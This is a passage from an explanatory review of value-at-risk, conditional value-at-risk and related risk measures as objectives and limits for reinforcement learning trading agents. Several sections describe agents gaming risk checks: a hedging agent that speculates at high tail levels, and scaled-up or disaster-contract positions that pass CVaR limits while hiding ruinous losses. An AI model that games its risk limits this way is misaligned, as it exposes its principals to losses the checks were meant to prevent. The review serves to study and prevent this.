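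The reassuring result also weakens when volatility varies. Barucci and Cosso report that Leippold and colleagues (2006) could not establish whether the limit generally raises or lowers risk-taking, and gave examples in which it leads banks to increase their exposure when volatility is high. Barucci and Cosso studied an asset that becomes more volatile as its price falls and can become worthless. In most settings they tried, investors slightly more risk-averse than one with logarithmic utility took more risk because the limit might bind later, while those slightly less risk-averse took less. The effects were small because the method only works for investors close to the logarithmic case, where the effect is zero.

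*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* found that sudden price jumps move the investor towards insuring the whole portfolio, which eases the problem of larger losses in the worst states. It also found that an investor who underestimates the risk of jumps will break the VaR limit. A learning agent could easily underestimate this risk if its training data contain few jumps.

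When many investors have VaR limits, their trading also moves prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, the limits raise volatility when the market is falling and lower it when the market is rising. In 2002 Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, objected that this model assumes all regulated investors drop their limits on the same day, which causes an unrealistic jump in prices. In their version, which avoids the jump, the limits usually reduce volatility and make severe falls less likely. But in very bad states the regulated investors still gamble, and in some cases extreme losses become more likely, especially when the tail level is high or investors consume a large share of their wealth.

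### Why bank rules moved away from VaR

Bank regulators once relied on VaR. From January 1998, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allowed large banks to use it to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the 2008 financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the market-risk rules, which had left banks with too little capital to absorb their losses. The Committee adopted a revised framework in January 2016 and a final version in January 2019.

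The new framework replaces VaR with expected shortfall, another name for conditional value at risk. In its March 2026 proposal to adopt the change in the United States, the Federal Reserve (2026) says the new measure "better accounts for tail risk". In the running example, if the crash cost 600 million instead of 60 million, the 5% VaR of selling insurance would still be a profit of 4 million, but any average that includes the crash would be far worse.

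Many countries have been slow to apply the new rules. Canada and Japan had applied them by mid-2024, but the EU postponed them twice, to 1 January 2027, mainly because it feared that its banks would be at a disadvantage against American ones. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief from that date, including a multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, with a possible extension of three more, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Britain plans to introduce the standardised approach, which uses fixed regulatory formulas, in 2027, and the rules for banks' own models in 2028. The US Federal Reserve's board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on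 Bank Capital*.

Even where the new rules apply, expected shortfall matters mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate market-risk capital. The European Commission describes the use of such models worldwide as very limited so far. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the June relief had done little to encourage their use in Europe.

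## Averaging the worst outcomes with conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst share of cases, and the tail level α sets that share. When outcomes are profits, a higher CVaR is better. CVaR replaced VaR in the Basel rules.

At a tail level of 5%, the worst outcomes for bonds are all profits of 1 million, and those for the diversified book are all losses of 4 million. For crash insurance, the worst 5% consists of the crash, which has a probability of 3%, and another 2% of ordinary quarters with a profit of 4 million:

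(0.03 × (−60) + 0.02 × 4) / 0.05 = −34.4

| Strategy | Mean profit (millions) | Profit at the 5% VaR | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diversified book | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Selling crash insurance | 2.08 | 4 | −34.4 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. For a payoff Z, it rests on this formula:

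CVaR = max over y of { y − E[max(y − Z, 0)] / α }

Here y is a trial target, from which the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 20 when α is 5%. For crash insurance, a target of 0 gives 0 − 1.8/0.05 = −36, and a target of 4 gives 4 − 1.92/0.05 = −34.4. At a target of 5, the ordinary quarters fall short too, and the result drops to −53.4. The best target is therefore 4, which is also the profit at the 5% VaR.

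Many papers use a shorter definition of CVaR. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines it as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. This is correct when returns vary continuously, but every outcome of selling insurance is at or below the VaR of 4 million, so the result is the ordinary mean, 2.08 million. An agent that maximised this number would sell crash insurance. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to distributions with jumps, which arise whenever a model uses a finite list of scenarios. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. For insurance, that is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−60), which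 again gives −34.4 million.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet:

- Monotonicity: a position that pays at least as much as another in every outcome is no riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain sum of cash reduces the risk by exactly that sum.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
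- Subadditivity: the risk of a merged position is never greater than the sum of the separate risks.

CVaR meets all four conditions once its sign is reversed, so that a larger number means more risk. Variance fails monotonicity, which is why a variance penalty could lead an agent to destroy part of a prize. VaR fails subadditivity, which is why it ranked doubling one insurance book above running two independent ones. CVaR reverses that ranking, since the 5% CVaR is −68.8 million for the doubled book and about −57.2 million for the two independent books.

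A coherent measure doesn't necessarily match what the principal wants. The mean and the worst possible outcome also satisfy all four conditions (again with the sign reversed), yet neither leads the agent to choose the diversified book.

### CVaR as an objective and as a limit

An agent that maximises 5% CVaR ranks bonds first, the diversified book second and insurance last. It avoids the ruinous strategy but is too cautious for this principal, because nothing outside the worst 5% of outcomes affects its score. It would still prefer bonds to a new strategy that earned 0.9 million in half of all quarters and 20 million in the other half, because the CVaR of bonds is 1 million and that of the new strategy is 0.9 million. It would also have no reason to accept the free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10, because the worst 5% of outcomes are zero either way.

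The alternative is to keep mean profit as the objective and put a limit on CVaR:

maximise E(G) subject to 5% CVaR ≥ −5

This rules out insurance. Of the two remaining strategies, the diversified book has the higher mean, so the agent chooses it, as the principal wanted. Any limit from −4 down to just above −34.4 gives the same result. Krokhmal and colleagues showed how to solve problems of this form for share portfolios. They also suggested setting several CVaR limits at different tail levels, which lets a designer restrict moderate and extreme losses separately.

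Maximising CVaR therefore means making the worst quarters as good as possible regardless of the effect on profit, whereas limiting it means earning as much as possible while the worst 5% of quarters lose no more than 5 million on average. Someone who says "profit while managing risk" usually means something closer to the limit, although the result depends on both the tail level and the limit chosen.

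### Training on the worst episodes

The standard way to train an agent on CVaR is a policy gradient method that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with good results become more likely. The CVaR version finds the return q at the edge of the worst α share of the batch, discards every episode above it, and estimates the direction of improvement as:

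1/(αN) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log P(actions in episode i)

N is the number of episodes in the batch, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and the sum covers only the worst episodes. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make that episode's actions more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, especially when the episode's return is far below q.

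With 100 episodes and a tail level of 5%, the method keeps the five worst. Suppose the agent sold insurance in all 100 episodes, and three of them had crashes. The method then keeps those three and two ordinary quarters. Here q is 4 million and each crash has a weight of −64, so the update correctly makes selling insurance less likely.

The other 95 episodes help only to estimate q. The agent would need to run 2,000 episodes per update to learn from 100 bad ones. The same ratio applies when CVaR is a constraint instead of the objective. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size in that case as the tail level times the number of episodes.

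The method can also learn nothing from an especially bad batch. If the 100 quarters of selling insurance include five or more crashes, which happens about 18% of the time, q is itself −60 million, so all five weights are zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Blindness to success

Discarding good episodes also causes a problem that Greenberg and colleagues called blindness to success. A bad return can come from bad luck or bad decisions. A cautious agent should prepare for bad luck, but it also needs to learn which decisions work, and it discards most of the episodes with good decisions.

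The example was a maze in which the agent earned 16 points for reaching a target and lost one point per step, up to 32. The short route crossed a zone where the agent had a 20% chance of losing an average of 32 points to a guard. The long route avoided the guard and had the best 5% CVaR. During training, the standard method took the long route in as many as half of its episodes, but none of these were ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target. They had the same return of −32, so the update was zero.

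Larger batches don't solve this. Greenberg and colleagues considered a policy whose worst 25% of episodes all have the same return. They proved that, with a 5% tail level and 400 episodes per batch, the policy has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates.

Blindness to success can make an agent more cautious than its objective requires. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and has six chances to bet, each with an 80% chance of winning. The policy with the best 20% CVaR does place bets, but the standard method learned to bet nothing. A principal watching this agent might wrongly conclude that CVaR was too cautious an objective for the game.

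The remedy Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 had two parts. Training began with a tail level of 100%, which is ordinary expected reward, and lowered it gradually to the target. The simulator also generated difficult conditions more often than they would naturally occur, and the algorithm corrected for the difference. In the maze, the agent settled on the short route when training only lowered the tail level gradually, but found the long route when training used both parts. In a driving task with a 1% tail level, the combination reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The method requires some control over the training conditions. A designer can make crashes more frequent in a simulated market, but not in a fixed historical record.

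### Remedies that use every episode

Methods from 2025 and 2026 keep all the episodes and don't need to control the environment. In Mead and colleagues' return capping, the agent replaces every return above a cap C with C and then maximises the average. The agent can still learn from good episodes how to reach the cap, but it gains nothing by exceeding it. Mead and colleagues proved that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR.

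Mead and colleagues tested return capping on a harder version of the guarded maze, where it learned the safe route in all six runs. The standard method never reached the target. A stronger version of the standard method, which they built as a baseline, found the safe route in two of six runs.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it by moving C gradually towards the VaR of the current policy, subject to a minimum. In the running example, the right cap is 1 million, the VaR of bonds. With that cap, bonds average 1 million, insurance −0.83 million and the book −1.5 million, so the agent buys bonds, which maximises CVaR. But if the agent already sells insurance in almost every episode, and its batches are large enough to measure VaR accurately, the cap moves to 4 million. Insurance then averages 2.08 million, bonds 1 million and the book 0, so the agent keeps selling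 insurance even though this has by far the worst CVaR.

Starting with a low cap avoids this trap. In Mead and colleagues' maze experiments, starting from a low minimum cap worked better than starting from the theoretically correct one, which led agents to settle on the short route past the guard.

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) instead used the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all tail levels from 0 to α. They added this average to the objective as a second expression for CVaR, which leaves the best policy unchanged but gives the agent another way to learn. For each state, the agent estimates the quantiles of its future return, meaning the values that the return falls below with given probabilities. It can update these estimates after every step of every episode, including episodes with high returns.

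Luo and Delage used batches of 20 episodes. In their maze, the tail level was 10%, so the standard method learned from only two episodes per update, and it failed. Over ten runs, the combined method quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping earned high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, even though they gave it the correct cap.

Their other two tests are less informative about trading profit for safety. In one, a spacecraft received a random bonus, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, for landing on the right. Only the combined method learned to land on the left almost every time, but avoiding the bonus did not lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues had already criticised this design, and in their own version they added 70 points for landing on the right. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the quantile part of their method always converges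 to the best policy.

Reward redistribution starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed target y, maximising CVaR amounts to minimising the average shortfall below y, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the state includes the profit so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed this in 2011, but their agent is rewarded only at the end of the episode, so it has trouble learning which actions helped. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent at each step for any reduction in its shortfall and penalises it for any increase. Suppose the target is 4 million and there is no discounting. An agent that loses 10 million, gains 12 million and then gains 5 million receives rewards of −10, +12 and +2. The last reward is only 2 because the agent was 2 million short of the target, and profit beyond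 the target doesn't count.

Without discounting, these are the same step-by-step rewards that return capping uses. The main difference is that Muni and colleagues solve the problem for every target in a grid and then choose the best one. In the running example, the best policy for a target of 4 is selling insurance, which gives −34.4, and the best for a target of 1 is buying bonds, which gives 1. Comparing these two values leads to choosing bonds, so the agent cannot get stuck with the wrong cap.

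Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a map with craters, using a grid of 5,000 targets. The algorithm converged after 50,000 training iterations, and a single run produced policies for every tail level from 1% to 100%. At low tail levels, the robot took a longer route with fewer craters. So far they have tested the method only on problems small enough that the algorithm can store a value for every combination of state, target and action. A realistic market has too many combinations for that.

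### Giving weight to every outcome

These remedies help an agent maximise CVaR, but an agent that succeeds will still choose bonds. Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, change the objective itself. They sort the outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average:

ρ(Z) = ∫ q(u) φ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here q(u) is the outcome at position u in the sorted list, and φ(u) is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and never rise as outcomes improve, which makes the measure coherent. The mean gives every outcome the same weight, while 5% CVaR gives a weight of 20 to the worst 5% and zero to the rest. Designers can choose weights between these two to suit an application's risk tolerance. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies this class of measures to the safety training of language models.

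The simplest intermediate choice is a mixture, ω × mean + (1 − ω) × CVaR. With ω = 0.9, the diversified book scores 1.4, bonds 1 and insurance about −1.6, which matches the principal's order. Any ω between about 0.83 and 0.97 gives that order. Below this range bonds rank first, and above it insurance ranks above bonds. The mixture avoids the excessive caution of pure CVaR, but someone must choose ω, as with λ in the variance penalty.

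Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, train agents on such measures by alternating between two steps. The agent first estimates the whole distribution of its returns and uses the weights φ to build a function that scores each possible return. It then improves its policy to raise the average score. For pure CVaR, the score rises with the return up to the VaR and stays flat above it, as in return capping. Giving some weight to the mean makes the score rise everywhere, so the agent can also learn from its best episodes.

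Moghimi and Ku tested this on a portfolio of American shares, gold and cash, with a trading cost of 0.25%. The agents learned from a fixed record of an expert agent's trades, without interacting with the market. The table shows the agents' scores over periods of 63 trading days in the last fifth of the data, which was not used for training. A score of 0 represents a random policy and 100 represents the expert. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

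| Weight on the mean (ω) | Mean score | 20% CVaR score | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.2 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 1.7 | 24.2% |
| 0.6 | 96.3 ± 6.1 | 5.8 ± 8.9 | 23.4% |
| 0.4 | 94.3 ± 5.7 | 11.7 ± 15.5 | 21.2% |
| 0.2 | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 | 15.3% |
| 0 (pure CVaR) | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 | 24.5% |

Lowering ω from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the mean score by about 15 points, improved the CVaR score by about 30 points, and cut the largest drawdown from 24.2% to 15.3%. Pure CVaR had the highest average CVaR score, but the runs differed so much that this lead means little, and its drawdown was no better than that of the risk-neutral agents. In the training period, ω = 0.2 had a better CVaR score than pure CVaR, 28.6 compared with 22.7. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to more stable training, although the variation between runs was again larger than the difference.

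The mixture lowered the score in a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, again with a fixed set of training data. An ordinary agent had a 20% CVaR score of 56.6, while the same algorithm trained on the mixture scored 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the worst outcomes are hard to estimate because few samples fall among them, and the mixture gives those noisy estimates the most weight.

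## How agents exploit the tail level and the scale of their bets

CVaR includes the losses that VaR ignores, but someone still has to choose the tail level, and an agent can profit from a bad choice. At any tail level α of 3% or more, the CVaR of crash insurance is:

(0.03 × (−60) + (α − 0.03) × 4) / α = 4 − 1.92/α

A higher α brings in more ordinary quarters, which dilute the same crash. The table shows the CVaR of the three strategies in millions.

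| Tail level | Bonds | Diversified book | Crash insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | −4 | −34.4 |
| 30% | 1 | −4 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1 | −0.57 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2.08 |

An agent that maximises CVaR buys bonds at tail levels below 64% and sells crash insurance at levels above that. A designer who finds the agent too timid at a 5% tail level therefore can't get the principal's choice, the diversified book, by raising the level, because the agent switches directly from the safest strategy to the ruinous one.

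A limit on CVaR fails sooner. At a tail level of 5%, an agent that maximised mean profit while keeping CVaR at −5 million or better chose the book. Once the tail level exceeds about 21%, crash insurance also meets the limit, and the agent sells it because it has the highest mean. A designer might choose a tail level that high because it lets the standard training method learn from more of its episodes. A designer could also misread the notation, since finance papers call a 5% tail level "95% confidence". An agent that averaged the worst 95% of outcomes by mistake would sell insurance.

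### A hedging agent at eight tail levels

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) observed a similar switch in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* Their agent had sold a call option, which pays the buyer if a share index ends above a set price, and its only task was to trade the index so that it could cover the payout. The standard method, delta hedging, is to hold as many units of the index as the option's price moves when the index moves by one. In deep hedging, which Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2019, a neural network learns to choose holdings that minimise a risk measure of the final shortfall, here CVaR.

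The index and the option's strike price both started at 100. The option cost 3.16 and ran for 63 trading days, and the agents traded once a day. François and colleagues simulated the market with a model of changing volatility fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. They trained agents at eight tail levels on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested them on another 100,000. No agent could borrow more than 100.

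To see what the network had added, they subtracted the delta hedge's holdings from the agent's and treated the difference as a separate trading strategy. The table gives this strategy's average profit and its risk under the agent's own risk measure. A negative risk value means the strategy is less risky than doing nothing. R² is the share of the variation in the agent's holdings that the delta hedge explains.

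| Tail level | Average profit of the difference | Measured risk of the difference | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.372 | −1.306 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 1.372 | −1.167 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 1.371 | −1.038 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 1.371 | −0.807 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 1.370 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| 15% | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.773 |
| 10% | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.816 |
| 5% | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.808 |

At tail levels of 50% and above, the agent did not hedge. Its holdings were almost unrelated to the delta hedge, and its speculation earned an average of 1.37, or 43% of the option's price, with a small chance of very large losses. At 15% and below, the agent hedged slightly better than the standard method. At 5%, for example, its shortfall had a CVaR of 3.10, compared with 3.22 for the standard method. The difference strategy lost money on average at these levels, as expected of an agent that pays for protection.

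The average profit is almost identical at the five higher levels, so the agents probably all learned to hold as much of the index as the borrowing limit allowed, which was about 1.03 units at the start. A delta hedge for this kind of option starts at roughly half a unit. The simulated index grew by about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year, which made the extra half unit very profitable.

The speculating agent did well by its own objective. In the worst half of outcomes, the delta hedge fell short by 0.18 on average, while the agent trained at a tail level of 50% had an average surplus of 0.61. That result might have satisfied an investor, but the principal had asked for protection against a payout.

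These results don't establish that 15% is a safe tail level in general. François and colleagues tested no levels between 15% and 50%, and they used one option in one simulated market without trading costs. The market's strong growth also made speculation unusually attractive. If the index had grown more slowly, the agent would probably have kept hedging at somewhat higher tail levels.

François and colleagues define a statistical arbitrage as a strategy that costs nothing to enter and has negative measured risk. At a tail level of 50%, the difference strategy narrowly fails to meet this definition because its measured risk is 0.071, although the agent is plainly speculating. They therefore doubt that a remedy Buehler and colleagues proposed in 2021 is sufficient. It adjusts the simulated probabilities until no statistical arbitrage remains, which could leave strategies like this one in place.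 Using a risk measure that ignores gains is another possible remedy, but it would also reduce the agent's profits.

CVaR is still used as a hedging objective, for instance in *Deep kernel hedging* by Dupret, Hainaut and Motte (2026). The most relevant follow-up is *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* by François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in which the agent could trade a second option as well as the index. At a tail level of 5%, the difference between its strategy and a standard hedge had a measured risk between 1.58 and 1.78, depending on trading costs, so there was no sign of a speculative layer. But the training objective also penalized the probability of the agent falling far behind the value it had to cover at any point before the end. François, Gauthier and colleagues added this penalty because agents in earlier work had learned to raise their bets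 after losses to win the money back. The result therefore supports combining a 5% tail level with a penalty on speculation, but doesn't show how the agent would have behaved with CVaR alone.

### Multiplying a bet that shows no risk

In the first hedging experiment, the borrowing limit kept the speculation small. At tail levels of 80% and above, the difference strategy cost nothing and had negative measured risk. CVaR, like every coherent risk measure, scales in proportion to the position, so making the strategy ten times as large would have made its measured risk ten times as negative.

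Armstrong and Brigo (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*. They consider a position X that has a price of zero or less, a measured risk of zero or less, and some chance of a profit. If a trader already holds a portfolio Y that meets the risk limit, adding n copies of X gives:

ρ(Y + nX) ≤ ρ(Y) + nρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

Here ρ measures risk, so lower is better. The first step holds because merging positions never adds risk and risk scales in proportion to position size. The second holds because X has no measured risk. For any n, the enlarged portfolio still meets the limit and costs no more than before.

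The theorem concerns a trader who keeps the gains but doesn't bear extreme losses, such as an employee who can lose only their job, or the owners of a company with limited liability. This trader's expected gain grows without bound as n increases. Armstrong and Brigo also proved that the limit does restrain the trader if no such position X exists. Whether a limit works therefore depends on the market and the risk measure, and lowering the amount of risk allowed makes no difference.

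The theorem's main assumption is that the trader can buy any quantity at the same price per unit. This isn't true in real markets, because large orders move prices and exchanges demand collateral. The theorem does allow for a gap between buying and selling prices.

Crash insurance isn't a position of this kind at a tail level of 5%, since its CVaR is a loss of 34.4 million. Suppose, however, that the market also offers a contract against a much rarer disaster. The seller receives 1 million and pays out 40 million if the disaster happens, which has a probability of 0.1%. The 5% CVaR of one contract, as a profit, is:

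(0.001 × (−39) + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.2

A thousand disaster contracts have a 5% CVaR of 200 million in profit, but lose 39 billion in the disaster. An agent can also use the contracts to hide other risks. One book of crash insurance has a CVaR of −34.4 million, so a limit of −5 million prevents the agent from selling it. If the agent adds 150 disaster contracts, the combined CVaR rises to −4.4 million, which meets the limit, but the agent would lose 5.85 billion in the disaster.

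The disaster contract's price implies a probability of 1/40, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the actual one. Armstrong and Brigo show that in a complete market, where traders can build any pattern of payoffs, an exploitable position exists at tail level α exactly when the implied probability of some market states is at least 1/α times the actual one. A tail level of 5% requires a ratio of 20. For crash insurance the ratio is only 6.25/3, or about 2.1, so it is exploitable only at tail levels of 48% or more. Lowering the tail level helps because an agent then needs a more extreme mispricing to exploit.

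An agent that maximises mean profit under a CVaR limit will sell as many disaster contracts as it can, even if it has no limited liability and counts every loss in full, because each contract has a mean profit of 0.96 million. More generally, a position whose CVaR is not a loss can't have a negative mean, because the average of the worst outcomes can never exceed the average of all outcomes. Armstrong and Brigo credit Herdegen and Khan with independently reaching a similar conclusion in 2020 by studying agents that maximise expected return.

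### Looking for such positions in a real market

Whether exploitable positions exist depends on which assets the agent can trade and how their returns behave. If all returns follow normal distributions, as in Markowitz's model, exploiting a 1% tail level requires a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.67 over the investment period. Armstrong and Brigo consider such a ratio unrealistic for periods of a year or less. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, exploitable positions exist at every tail level as long as the share's expected return differs from the interest rate, because the ratio of implied to actual probability has no upper bound.

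Armstrong and Brigo studied a real market using the buying and selling prices of S&P 500 options on each day of one week in February 2014. All the options expired about five weeks later. For each day, they searched for the lowest tail level at which some portfolio of options was exploitable. This required a model of where the index might end up, and they tried two. The first simulated a million index returns from a model of changing volatility fitted to past data. The second was a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the option prices.

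With the second model, exploitable portfolios existed at tail levels below 0.01% on all five days. With the first, the lowest tail level at which they existed ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%, and repeating the simulation for the same day could move it across most of that range. Under both models, a CVaR limit at 1% or 5%, levels that designers use, was open to exploitation on every day of that week.

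A week of prices for one expiry date is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that a trader could scale up the portfolio without moving prices. Armstrong and Brigo also chose the second model to stay close to market prices, not as a realistic forecast. But an agent can pass a risk check without a real mispricing, because the check uses the risk manager's model. A portfolio that looks free of risk in that model will pass at any size, even if the model is wrong about the disaster.

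### Limits that grow faster than the bet

The earlier paper *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) describes the kind of payoff that such a trader wants. It pays a modest amount almost always and loses a huge amount with a tiny probability. The loss can be larger if it is rarer. For example, a loss of 100 with probability 1% and a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.01% both reduce the mean by 1 and have the same effect on a 5% CVaR.

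A trader for whom each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the last prefers the rarer, larger loss. If pain is the square root of the loss, the expected pain falls from 0.1 for a 1% chance of losing 100 to 0.01 for a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000. If pain is the square of the loss, it rises from 100 to 10,000. CVaR is the same for both payoffs, so it can't stop the trader from moving towards ever larger and rarer losses.

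Armstrong and Brigo therefore propose requiring a position's expected utility to stay above a set level, using a concave utility function, which makes each further unit of loss count for more. In their 2020 paper, they proved that for a finite list of assets at fixed prices, this limit fails only if the market contains a true arbitrage, a position that costs nothing, can make money and can never lose any. The proof requires utility to eventually fall faster than in proportion to the loss, but even a utility that falls with the loss to the power 1.1 is enough.

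They also recommend, but do not test, convex risk measures, which Föllmer and Schied introduced in 2002. These measures still reward diversification but allow the risk of a position to grow faster than its size. A well-known example is the exponential measure (1/θ) × ln E(e^(−θG)), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk.

The table compares three risk measures on the running example. The exponential measure uses θ = 0.1 per million. A negative value means the position is acceptable without any capital behind it.

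| Position | 5% CVaR (millions of profit) | Expected squared loss | Exponential measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified book | −4 | 8 | −0.3 |
| Crash insurance | −34.4 | 108 | 25.5 |
| 1 disaster contract | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 disaster contracts | 0.4 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 100 disaster contracts | 20 | 15,210 | 3,831 |

CVaR improves with each added contract, while the other two measures soon get worse. A limit of 10 on the expected squared loss allows the diversified book, excludes crash insurance and holds the agent to two disaster contracts. Two contracts would still lose 78 million in the disaster, more than enough to end this principal's business. A limit of 5 on the exponential measure holds the agent to one contract. Both limits prevent unlimited scaling, but the designer must still choose how steeply the measure rises and where to set the limit.

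Agents can still speculate even when they can't make unlimited bets. François and colleagues note that in 2021 Buehler and colleagues found a speculative component in hedging agents whose objective was based on the exponential measure.

There is also an argument for keeping risk proportional to size. Artzner and colleagues defended the rule that merging positions never adds risk partly by arguing that a firm might otherwise split itself into separate companies to escape its capital requirements. The table supports this argument, since a hundred trading agents with one disaster contract each would all pass the exponential limit while their employer faced a loss of 3.9 billion. Armstrong and Brigo reply that the argument is somewhat weaker since the financial crisis, and that larger institutions should face stricter rules because they ought to be better at managing risk. The practical solution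 for an organisation that runs many agents is to apply the limit to their combined position.

### Checking the limit throughout the period

The theorems so far cover a limit applied once, to the final outcome. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies the same kind of trader under a limit applied continuously, like the one Cuoco and colleagues modelled, using either VaR or CVaR over a short window ahead.

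If the trader can only hold a share and cash, the limit again caps the amount held. This works because reproducing a payoff with a rare, enormous loss would sometimes take an enormous number of shares. But the cap exists only if the share's Sharpe ratio is below a certain threshold. Above it, the expected gain from buying more shares outweighs the measured risk, so the limit allows a holding of any size.

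The bar depends on the tail level, the length of the window and the interest rate, but not on the amount of risk allowed. With an interest rate of zero and a CVaR limit, it equals the average size of the worst outcomes of a standard normal variable, divided by the square root of the window in years. In one of their examples, a tail level of 1% and a window of 30 trading days put the bar at about 7.7. The share's Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is well below that, so the limit works. A badly chosen tail level can defeat this remedy too, because at 95% the bar would drop to about 0.31, below the share's Sharpe ratio, and the trader could buy without limit.

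Once the risk limit constrains the trader, its size matters. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how a cautious manager would value the trader's activity in the same market. A small limit left the manager slightly better off than no trading. When the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred that the trader not trade.

The remedy fails again if the trader can buy and sell options freely. An option can carry an enormous loss at share prices that are currently unlikely, and the check uses only the current distribution of outcomes. If the share price falls towards those levels, the trader switches to a new option whose loss lies further away, in a position large enough to make up for what the first one lost. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a trader with limited liability can use this strategy to reach any expected utility below the maximum while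 complying with a CVaR limit at every moment. They suggest repeated limits based on concave utility as one possible answer.

### When a trained agent resembles such a trader

Armstrong and Brigo model traders who know the market and find the best position in it. Neither they nor Tse trained any agents, so applying their results to reinforcement learning is an inference, but common design choices can give an agent the same incentives. The 2017 theorem covers any objective that ignores losses beyond a certain size. An agent has such an objective if the designer clips large negative rewards to keep training stable, or if the episode ends when the account is empty and records no further loss.

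Suppose the simulated account holds 20 million and the episode ends at ruin. The crash then costs the agent 20 million instead of 60 million, and its mean profit from one book of insurance is 3.28 million, the same as for the owners of a company with limited liability. With ten books, the mean is 38.2 million, because the agent earns ten times the premium and still can't lose more than 20 million. If the risk limit uses the full losses, a 5% CVaR limit of −5 million still excludes crash insurance, and the agent would need something like the disaster contract to get around the limit.

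The problem is worse if the limit uses the same truncated returns as the reward, which is easy to do by accident, since both usually come from the same simulator. One book of insurance then has a 5% CVaR of:

(0.03 × (−20) + 0.02 × 4) / 0.05 = −10.4

This makes the risk limit ineffective and gives the agent a reason to sell five times as much insurance. If the simulator lets it sell five books, an ordinary quarter earns 20 million and the crash still costs 20 million, so the CVaR improves to −4 million and the agent passes. The true CVaR of five books is −172 million.

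The designer can prevent this by recording the full real loss in the return, even if the episode ends at that point. Capping each agent at one book also works in this example, because the limit already excludes a single book.

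## Risk judged over a whole episode or at each step

The designer of an agent that trades for years has to choose when to measure risk. They can apply a static risk measure once, at the start, to the episode's total profit, or apply a dynamic risk measure again at every step. The two approaches can lead to opposite actions in the same situation, even at the same tail level.

### A two-stage example

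This example uses a tail level of 50%, so CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. In the first stage, the agent gains or loses 10 million with equal chance and can't influence the result. It can then do nothing or take a gamble that gains 12 million or loses 8 million, again with equal chance.

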